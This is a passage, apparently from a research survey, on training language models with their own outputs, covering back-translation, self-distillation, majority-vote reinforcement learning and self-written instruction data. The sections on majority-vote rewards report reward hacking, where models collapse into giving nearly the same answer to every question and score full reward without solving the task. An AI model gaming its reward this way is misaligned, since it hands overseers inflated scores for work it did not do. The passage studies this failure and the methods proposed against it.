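If 15% of the labels in each class are wrong, c = 6, and μ is close to zero, the student's error is at most about 6%. At c = 3, the bound does not guarantee any improvement.

A counting argument shows why a student can't copy all of its wrong labels. If 15% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would disagree with 15% of them. Let V be the share of the data on which the student copies wrong labels. If the student always treats neighbours alike, it must also be wrong on the neighbours of those examples, which make up at least 6V of the data. At most 15% of the data has wrong labels, so the student contradicts correct labels on at least 6V − 15% of the data. It also disagrees with the wrong labels it didn't copy, another 15% − V, which brings its total disagreement to at least 5V. If V is more than 3%, the student matches its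 training labels worse than a perfect classifier would. A student that fits them at least as well can therefore copy wrong labels on at most 3% of the data, and a similar argument limits its new mistakes to another 3%.

The theorem covers one round. If the condition held for every group of mistakes, and the mistakes stayed evenly spread across the classes, further rounds would keep cutting the error, from 15% to 6% to 2.4%. Real loops usually level off much earlier, presumably because some groups of mistakes have too few correct neighbours. In the extreme case of a model that calls most bitterns herons, the theorem no longer applies because more than a third of the bittern labels are wrong, and smoothing will tend to turn the remaining correct labels into wrong ones.

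Blum and Mitchell's explanation of co-training required one classifier's mistakes to look like random noise to the other. Explanations based on expansion do not require this, which matters because a model's mistakes are not random. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a labelling model gets the same inputs wrong every time. They also weaken the consistency requirement, so that a student need only treat most examples like most of their neighbours, and they prove that researchers can in principle test for expansion on a finite sample.

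In their main example, the outcome depends heavily on the student. A crude rule labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can put all its weight on those two, which reproduces the rule exactly, including its mistakes. A student built on a pretrained model of sentence meaning is more accurate than the rule and can also handle reviews that contain neither word. On their account, a student corrects its teacher when it cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. The similarities in meaning between reviews that prevent it from fitting those mistakes come from earlier training on other text, so pretraining is another way for outside information to enter a loop.

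### Unseen combinations and changing errors

Mistakes can also cancel out if they keep changing. In *Revisiting Iterative Back-Translation from the Perspective of Compositional Generalization*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied tasks that require combining familiar parts in new ways, such as working out "jump twice" from "jump" and "run twice". A small network that had seen "jump" only on its own got 0.6% of such commands right. Iterative back-translation raised this to 99.6%, using commands and action sequences that included the missing combinations but were not matched to each other.

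In CFQ, a harder test, the model must write a database query that answers an English question. The test questions use the same elements as the training questions but combine them as differently as possible. On one version, MCD2, accuracy rose from 6.0% to 57.8%. T5-11B, a far larger network with extensive pretraining, scored 30.1%. The gain depended on real questions and queries with the new combinations. Guo and colleagues used 30% of the questions and 30% of the queries in a held-out set, and accuracy reached 71.5% when they used the whole set.

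Averaged over three versions of the test, only 16.0% of the initial generated queries were correct, but training on them still raised the score of the reverse system, which turns queries into questions, by 5.4 BLEU. As usual in back-translation, the faulty queries were inputs and the targets were real questions, so this result does not show that a model can learn from targets that are 84% wrong. Guo and colleagues suggest that the faulty pairs still contained some information about the unseen combinations. The reverse system learned to produce real questions that combined things in ways it had never seen.

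They then separated the effect of changing errors from the effect of better labels. The figures are average accuracies for turning questions into queries.

| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Human-made pairs only | 16.0 |
| Plus one fixed set of back-translations | 20.1 |
| Plus back-translations remade throughout training | 33.3 |
| Full loop, with both systems improving each other | 62.4 |

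In the 33.3% run, the reverse system trained only on the human-made pairs, so its output hardly improved. But the output kept changing slightly, and over the run the system turned each query into about 49 different questions. Hoang and colleagues, by contrast, back-translated their text once per round. If a faulty question never changes, the network learns its particular mistake, but across 49 faulty versions the mistakes vary while the correct parts recur, so the network mostly learns the correct parts. It would still learn a mistake that appeared in all 49.

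The MCD2 score rose most, from 33.3% to 62.4%, when the reverse system also trained on new material and its translations improved. Introducing simple questions before complicated ones raised the score further, to 69.1%.

### Noise first, then signal

If one round of self-training can remove random errors, more rounds should remove more of them, but they also do harm. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) calculates that harm in linear regression, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The first model learns from noisy human labels, and each later model learns only from new inputs that its predecessor has labelled. Each model has fewer training examples than parameters, so a later model can recover only part of what its predecessor learned.

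Random errors are spread over all directions in the space of parameters, and each round removes a fixed share of them. The true signal survives better if it lies in a direction in which the inputs vary a lot. Let s be the variance of the inputs in that direction, where it is 1 in every other, and let τ be the number of parameters per example, minus 1. The original noise error shrinks by a factor of 1 + τ each round. After t rounds, the share of the signal that remains is

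(s / (s + τ))^(t + 1)

The table applies their formulas to an illustrative case with s = 25, two parameters per example, a signal of strength 1 and label noise with variance 4.

| Round | Error from noise | Error from lost signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.04 | 0.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.14 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.31 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
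| 10 | 0.04 | 3.07 | 3.11 |

The total error falls for three rounds and then rises, and with enough rounds the model predicts zero for every input. Language models are far from linear, and most practical loops reuse seed data in each round, so these numbers do not apply to them. But the result shows that a loop can improve and then decline even when its designers change nothing between rounds.

### Changing the odds before training

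Engineers can also depart from the ideal deliberately, by altering the model's probabilities before drawing the labels. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Raising the sampling temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities of the possible tokens more equal, and truncation discards the least likely ones. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, the training target becomes

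q(v) ∝ p(v)^(1/T) for the tokens kept, and 0 for the rest

The gradient vanishes when T = 1 and truncation discards nothing. With other settings the model trains towards a reshaped version of itself.

In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained each model on programs it had written for about 10,000 programming problems. The model wrote one program per problem, and nobody checked whether the programs worked. After one round of training, Qwen3-30B-Instruct solved 55.3% of the problems on a coding test, up from 42.4%. Five other models gained between 2 and 8 points. Adjusting the original Qwen model's temperature without training it never raised its score above 43.5%.

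Zhang and colleagues explain the gain by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At some positions, only one token works, and any of the many improbable alternatives would break the program. At others, several tokens lead to different workable solutions. If a program has 200 positions of the first kind and the model has a 1% chance of picking a wrong token at each, it gets them all right 13% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, it gets them all right 82% of the time. Training on truncated samples suppresses the improbable tokens, so the model can vary its approach where several tokens work, with less risk of an error where only one does.

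They also tried to break the method by setting the temperature to 2 and turning off truncation during labelling. About 62% of the resulting answers contained no usable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish. Training on them still raised the score to 48.1%, as long as the trained model used truncation during testing. Correct programs therefore can't explain most of the gain. However, *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) reports that training on a model's unfiltered answers can hurt performance, and that filtering them through the model's own checks brought further improvement in several domains.

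### More confident, no more accurate

Changing the odds can also do damage that doesn't show up in an accuracy score. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) ran five rounds of self-training on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. In each round, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia questions and trained on its answers, with no filter and no seed data. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions barely changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%.

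The model did become more overconfident with training. The original model was already very overconfident, with an average confidence of 96%, so Sumit and colleagues first rescaled its probabilities to match its accuracy. With the same rescaling, the model after five rounds was overconfident by 4.9 percentage points. Among the fifth of the questions on which it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, or about eight more wrong answers in 120. They could correct most of the general overconfidence by rescaling again, even without labels, but rescaling cannot in general fix how a model ranks its answers.

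Sumit and colleagues traced the change to two common design choices, one of which was truncation. Their sampler kept the most probable tokens until their combined probability reached 95%, so any token that reached 95% alone was always chosen. This happened at 73% of steps in the original model and 90% after five rounds. A more confident model produces less varied labels, which make the next model even more confident.

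The other was training twice on each answer. Suppose a model gives "heron" a probability of 0.7 for each of ten different photographs and draws one label for each. About seven will get "heron" and three "bittern". Fitting those labels closely might raise the probability of "heron" to 0.9 for the seven and lower it to 0.23 for the three. The average is still 0.7, but the model is now more certain about every photograph without having learned anything about them. A second pass over the same labels moves the probabilities further in the same direction.

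Entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model was as it wrote its answers, fell by 60% over four rounds. Sumit and colleagues then removed the causes and measured how much entropy survived each round:

| Version of the loop | Entropy kept per round | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two passes, truncated samples | 79.5% | 3 |
| Two passes, no truncation | 85.6% | 1 |
| Two passes over half the answers | 88.1% | 3 |
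| One pass, truncated samples | 94.4% | 3 |
| One pass, no truncation | 100.3% | 1 |

Repetition caused most of the damage. The version that used half the answers took the same number of training steps as a single pass, so fewer steps alone don't explain the benefit of a single pass. With both causes removed, entropy stayed flat, as expected from the zero gradient, but this result comes from a single run. That model also finished underconfident by 7.3 points on the multiple-choice questions, so steady entropy in a model's own answers does not guarantee accurate confidence elsewhere.

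Varied labels helped here too, as they did for Guo and colleagues. When the model trained on two separately sampled answers to each question, without truncation, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. A random correct answer had higher confidence than a random wrong one 74% of the time, compared with 70% under the standard loop, although the model became underconfident overall.

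These results are a warning for loops that use the model's own confidence to verify its answers, as classic self-training does. Sumit and colleagues tested a simple version that kept only the more confident half of the answers in each round. In a single run, the model ended 4.6 points overconfident, while training on a random half left its confidence almost unchanged.

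## Why does training on a model's majority answer first help and then fail?

Training on all of a model's own answers equally teaches it nothing on average, so a verifier has to favour some of them. The easiest verifier to use is a majority vote. Engineers sample several answers to a question and treat the most frequent one as correct, so they don't need an answer key. Training on these majority-vote labels has improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on true answers, even on problems where most of the labels were wrong. In longer runs, it has also produced models that give the same answer to nearly every question.

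### One question and ten answers

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used majority-vote labels for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores each attempt with a number called a reward, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the same questions that will later test it, without seeing the answers. A round works as follows:

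1. Sample 64 responses to each question and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most frequent answer as the label.
3. Keep 32 of the responses. Give a reward of 1 to those that match the label and 0 to the rest.
4. Subtract the question's average reward from each reward. Training makes a response more likely if the result is positive and less likely if it is negative.
5. Update the model on a batch of questions, then return to step 1 with the updated model.

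Suppose the true answer to a question is 24 and the model gives ten responses.

| Final answer | Times given | Reward from the vote | Reward from the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 24 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Seven other answers | 1 each | 0 | 0 |

The average reward from the vote is 0.2, so training pushes the two 18s up with a weight of 0.8 and pushes every other answer, including the correct one, down with a weight of 0.2. The label is wrong, but seven of the ten rewards are what the true answer would have given. Zuo and colleagues call this a "Lucky Hit". On AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, the labels from one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model were initially right only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were right. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that few matched the wrong label.

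The 92% is less impressive than it looks because the model solved only about 13% of these problems per attempt. A reward of 0 for every response would have been right about 87% of the time, but the model would have learned nothing from it.

The training still raised the model's accuracy from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell slightly, from 29.1% to 27.7%. Some of the gain probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, a smaller model's average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624 while its accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2%.

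That can't be the whole explanation. If training only taught the model to give its original majority answer to each question, its accuracy could not exceed that of the original majority, which was 66.4% on MATH-500. The trained model scored 83.4%, so training on some questions must have changed its answers to others.

### Wrong labels in a large batch

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by the combined effect of the whole batch. All questions share the model's parameters, and each update sums the gradients from every question in the batch. With 64 to 128 questions per batch, a question's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. In one model's first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the questions they compared. They estimate that the combined update still made correct answers more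 likely on 82% of those questions.

A wrong label therefore does little damage alone. Many wrong labels do damage if they push the model in the same direction. To measure this, Wilson and colleagues computed two updates from the same responses, G_gold using the true answers and G_vote using the majority-vote labels, and split the second into two parts:

G_vote = (1 − β) × G_gold + E

Here E is perpendicular to G_gold. The shrinkage, β, is the share of the correct update that is missing when the model trains on majority-vote labels. It acts much like a lower learning rate, because it shortens the step without changing its direction. The misdirection, R, is the length of E divided by the length of G_gold, and it changes the step's direction.

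For a batch of B questions, a share ε of them with wrong labels,

R² = ε × (s_e / s_g)² × [1 + (εB − 1) × ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1) × ρ_g]

Here s_e is the typical size of the perpendicular error from one wrong label, and s_g is the typical size of one question's correct gradient. Error coherence, ρ_e, measures how much the errors from different questions point in the same direction. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The same measure for the correct gradients is ρ_g.

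The formula follows from how vectors add. A hundred vectors of length 1 that point in random directions add up to a vector of length about 10, while a hundred that point the same way add up to one of length 100. If the errors are unrelated and the correct gradients share even a weak common direction, the correct part of the sum grows faster than the error as the batch gets larger.

Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong, the errors are as large as the correct gradients, and ρ_g is 0.02. The misdirection is then:

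| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Coherent errors (ρ_e = 0.045) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

With no shrinkage, a misdirection of 0.04 turns the update by about 2 degrees, and one of 0.45 turns it by about 24 degrees. A large enough batch makes the misdirection negligible at any error rate if the errors are unrelated, but no batch size brings it below ε × (s_e / s_g) × √(ρ_e / ρ_g), which is 0.45 here, if they are coherent.

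The two coherence values in the example are realistic, although they come from different models. Wilson and colleagues measured a ρ_g of about 0.02 on Qwen3-4B-Base, for questions with a correct majority. The value of 0.045 is close to what they found on a smaller model when they deliberately made the errors coherent. The errors from actual majority votes had a coherence below 0.001, about the same as for random rewards.

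### Random and rule-based mistakes

To separate the number of errors from their direction, Wilson and colleagues took one model's responses with correct rewards and flipped some of the rewards. They chose the flips at random in one version and by a rule in the other, taking the reward from the longest correct responses and giving it to the shortest incorrect ones. They then estimated the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, corrected for the noise from using a limited number of questions. A cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated, and −1 means opposite.

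| Rewards flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, rule-based flips |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

(Values above 1 are estimation error.) Flipping rewards at random left the direction of the update intact, but when the rule flipped 31% of the rewards, the update pointed slightly away from the correct direction.

These percentages are measured over responses and the formula's ε over questions, so the two aren't interchangeable. The fall is also too steep to come from misdirection alone. A misdirection of 0.45 with no shrinkage gives a cosine of 0.91, so the rule must have cancelled much of the correct signal as well as adding a sideways component.

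Majority-vote rewards gave a cosine of 0.997 on the same responses. On all five models that Wilson and colleagues tested at the start of training, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error. A reward for length alone scored −0.42. A learned reward model, trained to predict which responses people prefer, scored 0.98, although its errors were more coherent than those of the rule-based flips. The damage therefore depends on how large the errors are and how much of the correct signal survives, as well as on how coherent the errors are.

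These are measurements of single updates. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested wrong labels over whole training runs. The researchers replaced some of the true answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer and kept those labels fixed. With up to 30% of the labels wrong, most models did about as well as with clean ones. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% wrong labels, but Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. Models can therefore tolerate many wrong labels, but how many depends on the model and on what it already knows about the subject.

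### What the vote does not teach

If the updates point the same way, training on votes might be expected to end up where training on true answers does. Wilson and colleagues checked by training Qwen3-4B-Base both ways, with the same questions at every step. After 20 steps, these were the results on MATH-500:

| | Gain in accuracy of a single answer | Majority answer correct (64 samples) |
|---|---|---|
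| Before training | – | 74.7% |
| Majority-vote labels | 24 points | 77.2% |
| True answers | 26 points | 84.5% |

Single answers improved almost equally, but the majority answer improved much less with majority-vote labels. This suggests that training on these labels mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer it would have reached by voting. The training also corrected some wrong majorities. Of 66 difficult test problems with a wrong majority answer, 13 had a right one after 20 steps, about three times as many as drawing fresh samples would produce. Of the 68 problems with a right majority answer, three became wrong.

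Doubling the batch size did not close the gap with training on true answers, so random error within each step is probably not the cause. Errors could also accumulate across steps. Over nine steps, the errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for the correct gradients. The total error grew slightly faster than it would have if the errors had pointed in random directions. The effect is small, but it could add up in practical runs, which can last for hundreds of steps.

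### Sharpening

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, studied longer training runs with intrinsic rewards. These rewards come entirely from the model's own outputs, such as a majority vote or the model's confidence in its own text. They argue that all such rewards lead to sharpening, meaning that probability moves towards answers the model already favours, whether or not they are right.

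For majority voting, let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer to a question. Suppose training optimises fully against one round's labels, with a penalty for moving away from the current model. The new probability is then

p_new = a × p / (a × p + 1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a, which is greater than 1 and is larger when the penalty is weaker. If a = 2, a probability of 30% rises to 46% after one round, then to 63%, 77% and 87%. The increase is the same whether or not the answer is correct.

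Real training takes only a small step towards this target in each round. He, Zuo and colleagues prove that p still approaches 1 if the majority answer stays the same and each update raises its probability by a reasonable amount. They give only a proof sketch for other intrinsic rewards. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a similar proof that majority voting makes the model converge on its most probable answer, even if that answer is wrong.

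Training on one problem at a time matched the theory closely. In four such runs, the majority answer's share of responses rose from between 7% and 15% to more than 98% after 50 steps. A separate test used a confidence reward on 25 single problems, and the model's preferred answer switched between right and wrong on only three of them. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred.

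The theorem treats each problem separately and assumes that the majority answer never changes, but this assumption does not always hold when problems share a model. When He, Zuo and colleagues trained a model on single problems where the best-rewarded response was mostly wrong, its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right. The corrected majorities in Wilson and colleagues' work are the same kind of effect.

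### Rise and fall

He, Zuo and colleagues found that sharpening first helped and then harmed Qwen3-1.7B-Base when they trained it on DAPO, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early on, training with majority voting matched or beat training with true answers on three competition tests. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell.

They found the same rise and fall with four other intrinsic rewards, although the models failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole response led to very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low entropy led to repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting and with a measure called self-certainty.

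Tuning mostly changed when the model collapsed. With the most stable settings, it lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Sampling more responses per question brought the collapse sooner. With 32 responses, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With 8 or fewer, it lasted for the whole pass through the data. More responses make the vote more reliable, but He, Zuo and colleagues think they also strengthen the push towards the majority answer.

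The claim that the collapse is inevitable goes further than the evidence. Reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout the run for one of the models tested, a small Qwen model already trained on worked reasoning. Most of the evidence also comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on DAPO with majority-vote rewards. Its accuracy on separate competition problems peaked at about twice the starting level after 400 to 600 steps, then fell. Its reward jumped around the same time. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer for every question.

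The failure is reward hacking, where a model earns a high reward without doing the intended task. The reward only compares a response with other responses to the same question, so a model that always gives the same answer scores perfectly.

Rahman and colleagues also found that training with majority voting improved Qwen2.5-3B on science questions for a while, but that the model collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Of the off-the-shelf models they trained this way, only those with extra mathematical pretraining improved without collapsing.

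### Why small sets of questions are safer

Training on a small number of problems can avoid the collapse. He, Zuo and colleagues trained the same model on subsets of DAPO of different sizes, for 600 steps each. Its performance stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. The stability with 32 problems and the collapse with 512 were both consistent across three random seeds.

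They then chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps every label was wrong, and the model was giving the same answer to each problem more and more often. It still improved on two competition tests.

Shafayat and colleagues offer an explanation, based on their training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Once all the responses to a question agree, every reward equals the average, so step 4 of the procedure gives each response zero and the question stops changing the model. A model can reach this point on 30 questions by settling on an answer to each one separately, but if thousands of new questions keep arriving, it may be easier to learn a habit that produces agreement on all of them, such as always giving the same answer.

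This is a conjecture, but it fits a measurement by He, Zuo and colleagues. After 600 steps, training on 512 problems had moved the model about twice as far from its starting point as training on 32. It would also help explain the good results in *TTRL*, where the test sets were small.

### From scattered errors to shared ones

Wilson and colleagues found that majority-vote updates point in the right direction, while He, Zuo and colleagues found that following them ruins the model. These findings seem to conflict because they come from different stages of training. The last checkpoint that Wilson and colleagues compared was at step 20, after 40 updates, while the collapses on DAPO and on science questions came after hundreds of steps.

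A possible reason for this change follows from the misdirection formula. Suppose a model often guesses 0 when it can't solve a problem. On hard questions its other answers are scattered, so 0 can win the vote with a small share of the responses. Training on these wrong labels makes the model guess 0 more often, so 0 wins on more questions. These errors all push the model in the same direction, so a larger batch no longer cancels them. The correct signal also disappears when none of the responses to a question is right. Even the true answer would then give every response zero reward, so the question contributes nothing to the correct update.

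The experiments show that at the start the errors are unrelated and the updates agree with the true labels, and that by the end the model gives one answer to almost everything. How training gets from the first state to the second is an inference, because Wilson and colleagues did not follow a run into collapse, and the experiments that did reach collapse did not report error coherence.

The noise tests by Rahman and colleagues offer some indirect support. Qwen models coped with 70% wrong labels on science questions when the labels were fixed in advance. A model that always answers 0 can match majority-vote labels, because they change with the model, but it can't match a fixed set of different labels. The comparison isn't clean, however, because 30% of the fixed labels were correct.

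### How long a model lasts

How soon a model collapses seems to depend on what it learned in earlier training. He, Zuo and colleagues define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agree with the true ones. Across seven models from three families, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary reinforcement learning with true answers. The measure predicted these gains at least as well as a common alternative, how often at least one of many attempts is right.

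The measure also takes less computation than full training. With settings that speed up the collapse, the seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and testing them all took less than a fifth of the tokens that full training would have needed. The definition of the measure requires comparing the rewards with the true answers to see when agreement falls below 1%, although He, Zuo and colleagues describe it as needing no true labels. The result also comes from only seven models.

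### Would a constant answer still win?

Researchers have proposed many methods for stabilising the loop. One way to assess each method is to check whether it would still give the full reward to a model that answers 0 to every question.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes Co-rewarding, which also looks for agreement across related versions of a question and uses a slowly updated copy of the model as a teacher. Comparing versions should help when an answer depends on how the question happens to be worded. But a model that answers 0 to the original question will also answer 0 to the rephrased one. The teacher can delay this outcome, but because it follows the model, it will eventually answer 0 too.

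Several other methods put less trust in weak votes:

- *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as a positive label only if it meets strict criteria, and uses negative labels to rule out other answers.
- RESTRAIN gives labels different weights and penalises responses with low confidence.
- *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with labels that might have been different if the model had produced another sample of responses.

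These changes make sense early in training, when votes are close and answers scattered. RESTRAIN, for example, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score across six tests from 38.0% to 51.0%, compared with 51.4% when training used true answers. But these changes don't protect against a constant answer, because it appears in every sample and wins unanimously with high confidence. TTRL-Guard is meant to intervene earlier, when correct answers start to disappear from the votes. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, such safeguards reduce the problem, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

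When He, Zuo and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model, it delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

Freezing the labels limits how much reward a model can earn by giving the same answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues had the original model vote on every question once, before training, and used the majority answers as labels throughout. A model that always answered 0 would then be rewarded only where the original majority answer was 0. Training became much more stable, and performance was comparable to the usual loop, but frozen labels can't improve as the model does. Wilson and colleagues found that at step 20, labels from the original model were almost as accurate as fresh ones but produced only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for fresh labels.

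Choosing easier questions also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the original model agreed with itself most, which they could do without knowing the true answers. The model didn't collapse in three passes through these questions, and it did about as well as a model trained with true answers on the full set. A constant answer would still earn full reward, but the model is probably less likely to start giving one because, at the start of training, it already answers each question consistently and gives different answers to different questions.

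The remaining methods use information from outside the loop. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other tests peaked at nearly the same step, so this small set was enough to keep most of the gain.

Rahman and colleagues first added information to a small Llama model by training it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on tens of thousands of worked solutions with correct final answers. Training on its own majority answers then improved the model, while the standard chat version of the same model did not improve or got worse. Leaving the reasoning out of the worked solutions removed the benefit.

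When an answer is easier to check than to find, a program can also correct the vote during training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates how a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the votes each round, and uses an outside tool to check answers so that the most popular one does not win automatically. A model that always answered 0 would then be rewarded only when 0 was correct or the tool missed the mistake.

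## What does a model gain by writing its own training tasks?

Majority voting turns questions into training data, but someone still has to supply the questions. If the model writes them too, its outputs determine both what the training covers and which answers count as correct.

### A data set grown from 175 tasks

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, tried this with GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. They wrote 175 tasks as seed data, each with one worked example, and had GPT-3 produce more:

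1. Show GPT-3 eight instructions, six written by people and two that it wrote earlier, and let it continue the list.
2. Have it write an input, where the task needs one, and an answer.
3. Discard any instruction that overlaps too much with one already in the pool (0.7 or more on ROUGE-L, a 0 to 1 measure of shared word sequences), and any that mentions images or other things GPT-3 can't handle.
4. Add the rest to the pool and return to step 1.

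This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples, and the researchers then trained GPT-3 on them. GPT-3 wrote all of the examples before this training, so although the pool grew in many steps, the model was trained on its own output only once.

Self-Instruct fine-tuned GPT-3 on tasks that the model had written itself. On 119 unfamiliar language tasks, the model's ROUGE-L score rose from 6.8 to 39.9 out of 100. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

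One of the researchers checked 200 of the generated examples. Of these, 92% had an instruction that described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input, 58% had a correct answer, and 54% met all three criteria.

### Format and knowledge

Faulty examples could still help because much of what GPT-3 had to learn was the format of a reply. Before training, it mostly wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should. If an example asks whether a review is positive or negative and gives the wrong answer, it still shows that the reply should be one of those two words, with nothing after it. On the 119 tasks, the score levelled off after a few hundred instructions, which is too few to teach many new facts.

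The loop also differed from the training recipe that has no effect, because GPT-3 wrote its answers with worked examples from the seed data in its prompt and was then trained to write such answers without those examples.

Wang, Kordi and colleagues also wrote 252 more practical tasks, such as drafting emails, and judged the model's replies themselves. The model kept improving on these tasks until it had trained on about 16,000 instructions. Correct answers mattered as well, since the result improved by another 10% when a stronger OpenAI model rewrote all the answers in the training data and the tasks stayed the same.

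### Real answers and invented questions

In Self-Instruct, as in forward translation, the model's mistakes are in the targets. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) moves them to the inputs. It used 502,000 passages from web pages as answers and had a model guess the instruction each one would answer. For a passage on the history of diamond cuts, the model wrote "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era."

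A version of LLaMA, Meta's language model, wrote the instructions after training on 3,200 human-written pairs, with the answer as input and the instruction as output. This is back-translation with web text in place of German and the instruction in place of machine-made English, so a badly worded instruction does limited harm.

The parallel is weaker for outputs, because almost any German newspaper sentence is something a translator might need to write, but many web passages would be a poor reply to any request. Li, Yu and colleagues therefore had a model trained only on the 3,200 human pairs rate each new pair on a five-point scale, and they added the best ones to the training data. The retrained model then rated all the pairs again, and they trained the final model on the pairs it selected. The instructions stayed the same in both rounds.

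To test the selection, one of the researchers marked 250 pairs by hand and judged 20% of them to be of high quality.

| Model that selected the pairs | Selected pairs that were good | Good pairs that it selected |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 44% | 9% |
| Second round | 52% | 44% |
| GPT-4, for comparison | 88% | 92% |

The second-round selection included many more of the good pairs, although nearly half of it was still poor. The first-round figures are rough because 9% of the good pairs is only four or five pairs. A small model trained on 100 pairs from the second-round selection scored 2 points higher than one trained on 100 pairs from the first, but each score had a standard error of 3 points.

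The model kept improving as more top-rated pairs were added, and the gains had not levelled off at 40,000 pairs, whereas adding more unselected pairs brought no improvement at any amount tested. The top-rated pairs were no better than the same number of human-written ones, and combining the two gave the best results.

The finished 65-billion-parameter model did well against others built on LLaMA. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred its replies to those of an older OpenAI model on 83.7% of test prompts, compared with 71.8% for a LLaMA model trained on 9,000 human-annotated examples.

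On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the training raised accuracy from 54.8% to 59.0%. But the original LLaMA scored 63.4% when its prompt included five worked examples. The model already had the knowledge the test required, so the training probably made that knowledge easier to use.

### Rewriting the answer

Web passages are often badly organised or padded. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) had a chat model, Llama-2-70B-chat, rewrite each passage as a reply to the invented instruction. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on several versions of the data and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its replies to those of the same older OpenAI model.

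| Answers in the training data | Pairs | Preferred by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Web passages, selected | 51,200 | 87.4% |
| Web passages, rewritten | 51,200 | 90.5% |
| Web passages, selected and rewritten | 51,200 | 91.7% |
| Web passages, selected and rewritten | 25,600 | 90.2% |
| Chat model's own answers to the selected instructions | 25,600 | 87.6% |

Rewriting helped more than selection. In the last two rows, the same chat model wrote answers with and without a web passage to work from, so the passages contributed something the model did not produce on its own. The rewritten answers also had more varied wording than the chat model's own answers, though slightly less than the original passages.

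Rewriting gives up part of the protection back-translation offers, because the targets are now partly machine-made. If the chat model changes a date while tidying a passage, the next model learns the wrong date as the right answer. Nguyen and colleagues warn that both the web text and the rewriting could make the trained model less factual, and they suggest adding checks. The preference scores don't show whether the model became less factual, since a judge can prefer a well-organised reply that contains an invented detail.

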